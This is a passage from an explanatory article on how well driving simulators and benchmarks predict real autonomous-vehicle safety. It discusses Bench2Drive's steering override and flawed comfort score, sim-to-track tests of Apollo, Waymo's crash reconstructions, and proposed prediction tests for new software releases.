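Bench2Drive has the opposite problem. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh et al., October 2026) shows that the benchmark's default controller can override the policy's steering. The controller computes one steering angle toward a point on the policy's planned path and another toward a target point on the route. It uses the route angle if that angle is smaller or the car is far off course. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. This can steer a drifting car back to its route, which hides the compounding error that closed-loop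 tests are supposed to reveal. It can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

The researchers removed this override on a ten-route subset of the benchmark. They then corrected a second fault, which had placed the target point much further ahead than in training (for UniAD, typically 65 m instead of 5 m).

| Policy | Driving score, default software | Without the steering override | With target points also corrected |
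|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

UniAD and VAD score about the same with the default software, and both are within five points of a program that ignores the road and steers toward the target point. With both corrections, VAD scores more than twice as high as UniAD. Ten routes are too few for precise scores, but UniAD's drop is too large to ignore. Six of the eight models in the study do not use the default controller, so the override does not affect every Bench2Drive result.

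### A comfort score that rewards standing still

Bench2Drive's comfort score has a more basic fault. It divides a drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits taken from nuPlan, which are based on human driving. nuPlan records 10 frames a second and measures angles in radians, while CARLA records 20 and uses degrees. Bench2Drive did not adjust for either difference, so it doubled the measured jerk and inflated the turning rate about 57 times. It also smoothed the data too little. As a result, it rates almost every segment in which the car moves as uncomfortable.

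A stationary car stays within every comfort limit, so getting stuck can raise its comfort score. A car that drives uncomfortably for 20 seconds and then gets stuck for 60 is rated comfortable in 60 of 80 one-second segments, a score of 75 percent. A car that drives just as uncomfortably but finishes the route scores 0.

Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. VAD and UniAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and each stood still for nearly half the time. Correcting the units and smoothing reduced the correlation to 0.66. It fell to 0.06 only when the researchers divided each route by distance instead of time, so that standing still added nothing to the score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this drop shows the bias is gone but doesn't show that the new score matches what passengers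 feel.

The fault in the original score also made it falsely appear that models that drove better were less comfortable (correlation −0.73). With the corrected score, the correlation was −0.42, which could easily be due to chance with only eight models, and it disappeared when the researchers compared models at the same speed.

### The same test in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The car used Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2 percent of 1,294 simulated runs.

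The researchers then ran seven of those cases on the real track with a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight runs of cases that had been unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one collision. Only one of the 15 runs of cases that had been safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the simulator was useful for finding dangerous situations.

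Simulation was much less useful for estimating how often failures occur. Putting these results into the formula above gives 0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15, or about 8 percent, four times the simulated rate. Most of that 8 percent comes from a single unsafe run of a case that had looked safe in simulation. The calculation probably overstates the failure rate, because ten of the 15 runs of "safe" cases used cases chosen for being close to failure. None of the five runs of clearly safe cases was unsafe, but five are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

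Repeated runs of the same case also varied widely. In one case, the closest distance on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. The car also took slightly different paths each time an identical simulation was repeated, even though the simulator was deterministic. This variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

Because of this variation, a tester needs to compare failure rates over many runs. If a case fails half the time in both simulation and reality, single runs disagree half the time even when the simulator is perfect. Measuring a failure rate near 50 percent to within ten percentage points takes about 100 track runs. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes for each run, so 100 runs of one case would take 17 to 25 hours.

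Scores also vary when a policy is retrained. Gao and colleagues trained the same policy three times with different random seeds, and the copies scored 0.902, 0.908 and 0.912 in AlpaSim. They treated a difference between two methods as real only if it exceeded 0.020 with three seeds per method, or 0.034 with one.

A simulator can rank policies well even when its absolute success rates are wrong. In the robot-arm experiments of *DREAM* (2026), simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, and the simulator ranked three kinds of policy correctly on both. But simulated success rates were usually 7 to 14 percentage points below the real rates. An error of that size would be tolerable for choosing a policy to develop further, but it would be much larger than the failure rates that matter for a driverless car.

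### Reconstructed human crashes

Waymo's tests of its system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, do not validate its simulator. The original crashes involved human drivers, so there are no real runs of Waymo's system to compare with the simulated ones.

The result probably depends less on the simulator when the system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, because it could often avoid the crash just by stopping at the light or staying in its lane. When it replaced the other driver, success probably depended more often on timing. If the reconstruction is off by half a second on when the other car came into view, a Waymo travelling at 15 m/s has 7.5 m more or less in which to stop.

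The sample also contains only crashes that humans had, so it can't be used to estimate how often a Waymo would crash where a human would not, as Waymo's cars did when they hit gates and chains. Because Waymo ran the study with its own software, an outside team would need the company's cooperation to replicate it.

Waymo could test the simulator more directly by reconstructing its own cars' crashes and near misses. It would run the software version that was driving at the time and check whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment and whether the outcome is the same. To detect whether the simulator makes the software look safer than it is, the sample would have to include crashes selected without using the simulator.

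### Predicting the record of a new version

Under the UN and EU rules described earlier, regulators already ask developers to justify their simulators. The EU's criteria are capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy is how well the simulator reproduces real measurements, and fitness for purpose is whether it suits the system and conditions under test. The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim being made. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that recorded images can support a claim about perception, but a claim about closed-loop driving also needs evidence about how the car's commands, its motion and its later observations affect one another.

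A more convincing test would be to predict a new software version's road record before it drives. The developer would freeze the software, the simulator and the assumed traffic, then give an independent body its predicted rates of hard braking, small gaps and crashes, with margins of error. After the cars had driven, the independent body would compare the results with the predictions.

Frequent events could quickly show whether a simulator's predictions hold on the road. If hard braking happens once every 1,000 miles, 5 percent of a fleet the size of Waymo's could measure its rate to within 20 percent in about five days. The whole fleet would need about a year to measure the rate of injury crashes with the same precision, because Waymo's rate is only 0.67 per million miles. A simulator that got hard braking wrong would deserve little trust on crashes, though accurate predictions of hard braking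 would not prove that it predicts crashes well.

The prediction also has to be more accurate than simply assuming that the new version will perform like the old one. If the injury rate barely changes between versions, that assumption is accurate without any simulation. The test is informative only when the simulator predicts a change, such as 30 percent less hard braking at merges and 10 percent more near cyclists. It should also cover several releases, because a single prediction could be right by luck.

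The predictions need enough detail to reveal specific faults. A forecast of the total crash rate for Waymo's August 2025 release could have been exactly right without revealing the school-bus fault. Only a separate prediction for encounters with stopped school buses could have exposed it.
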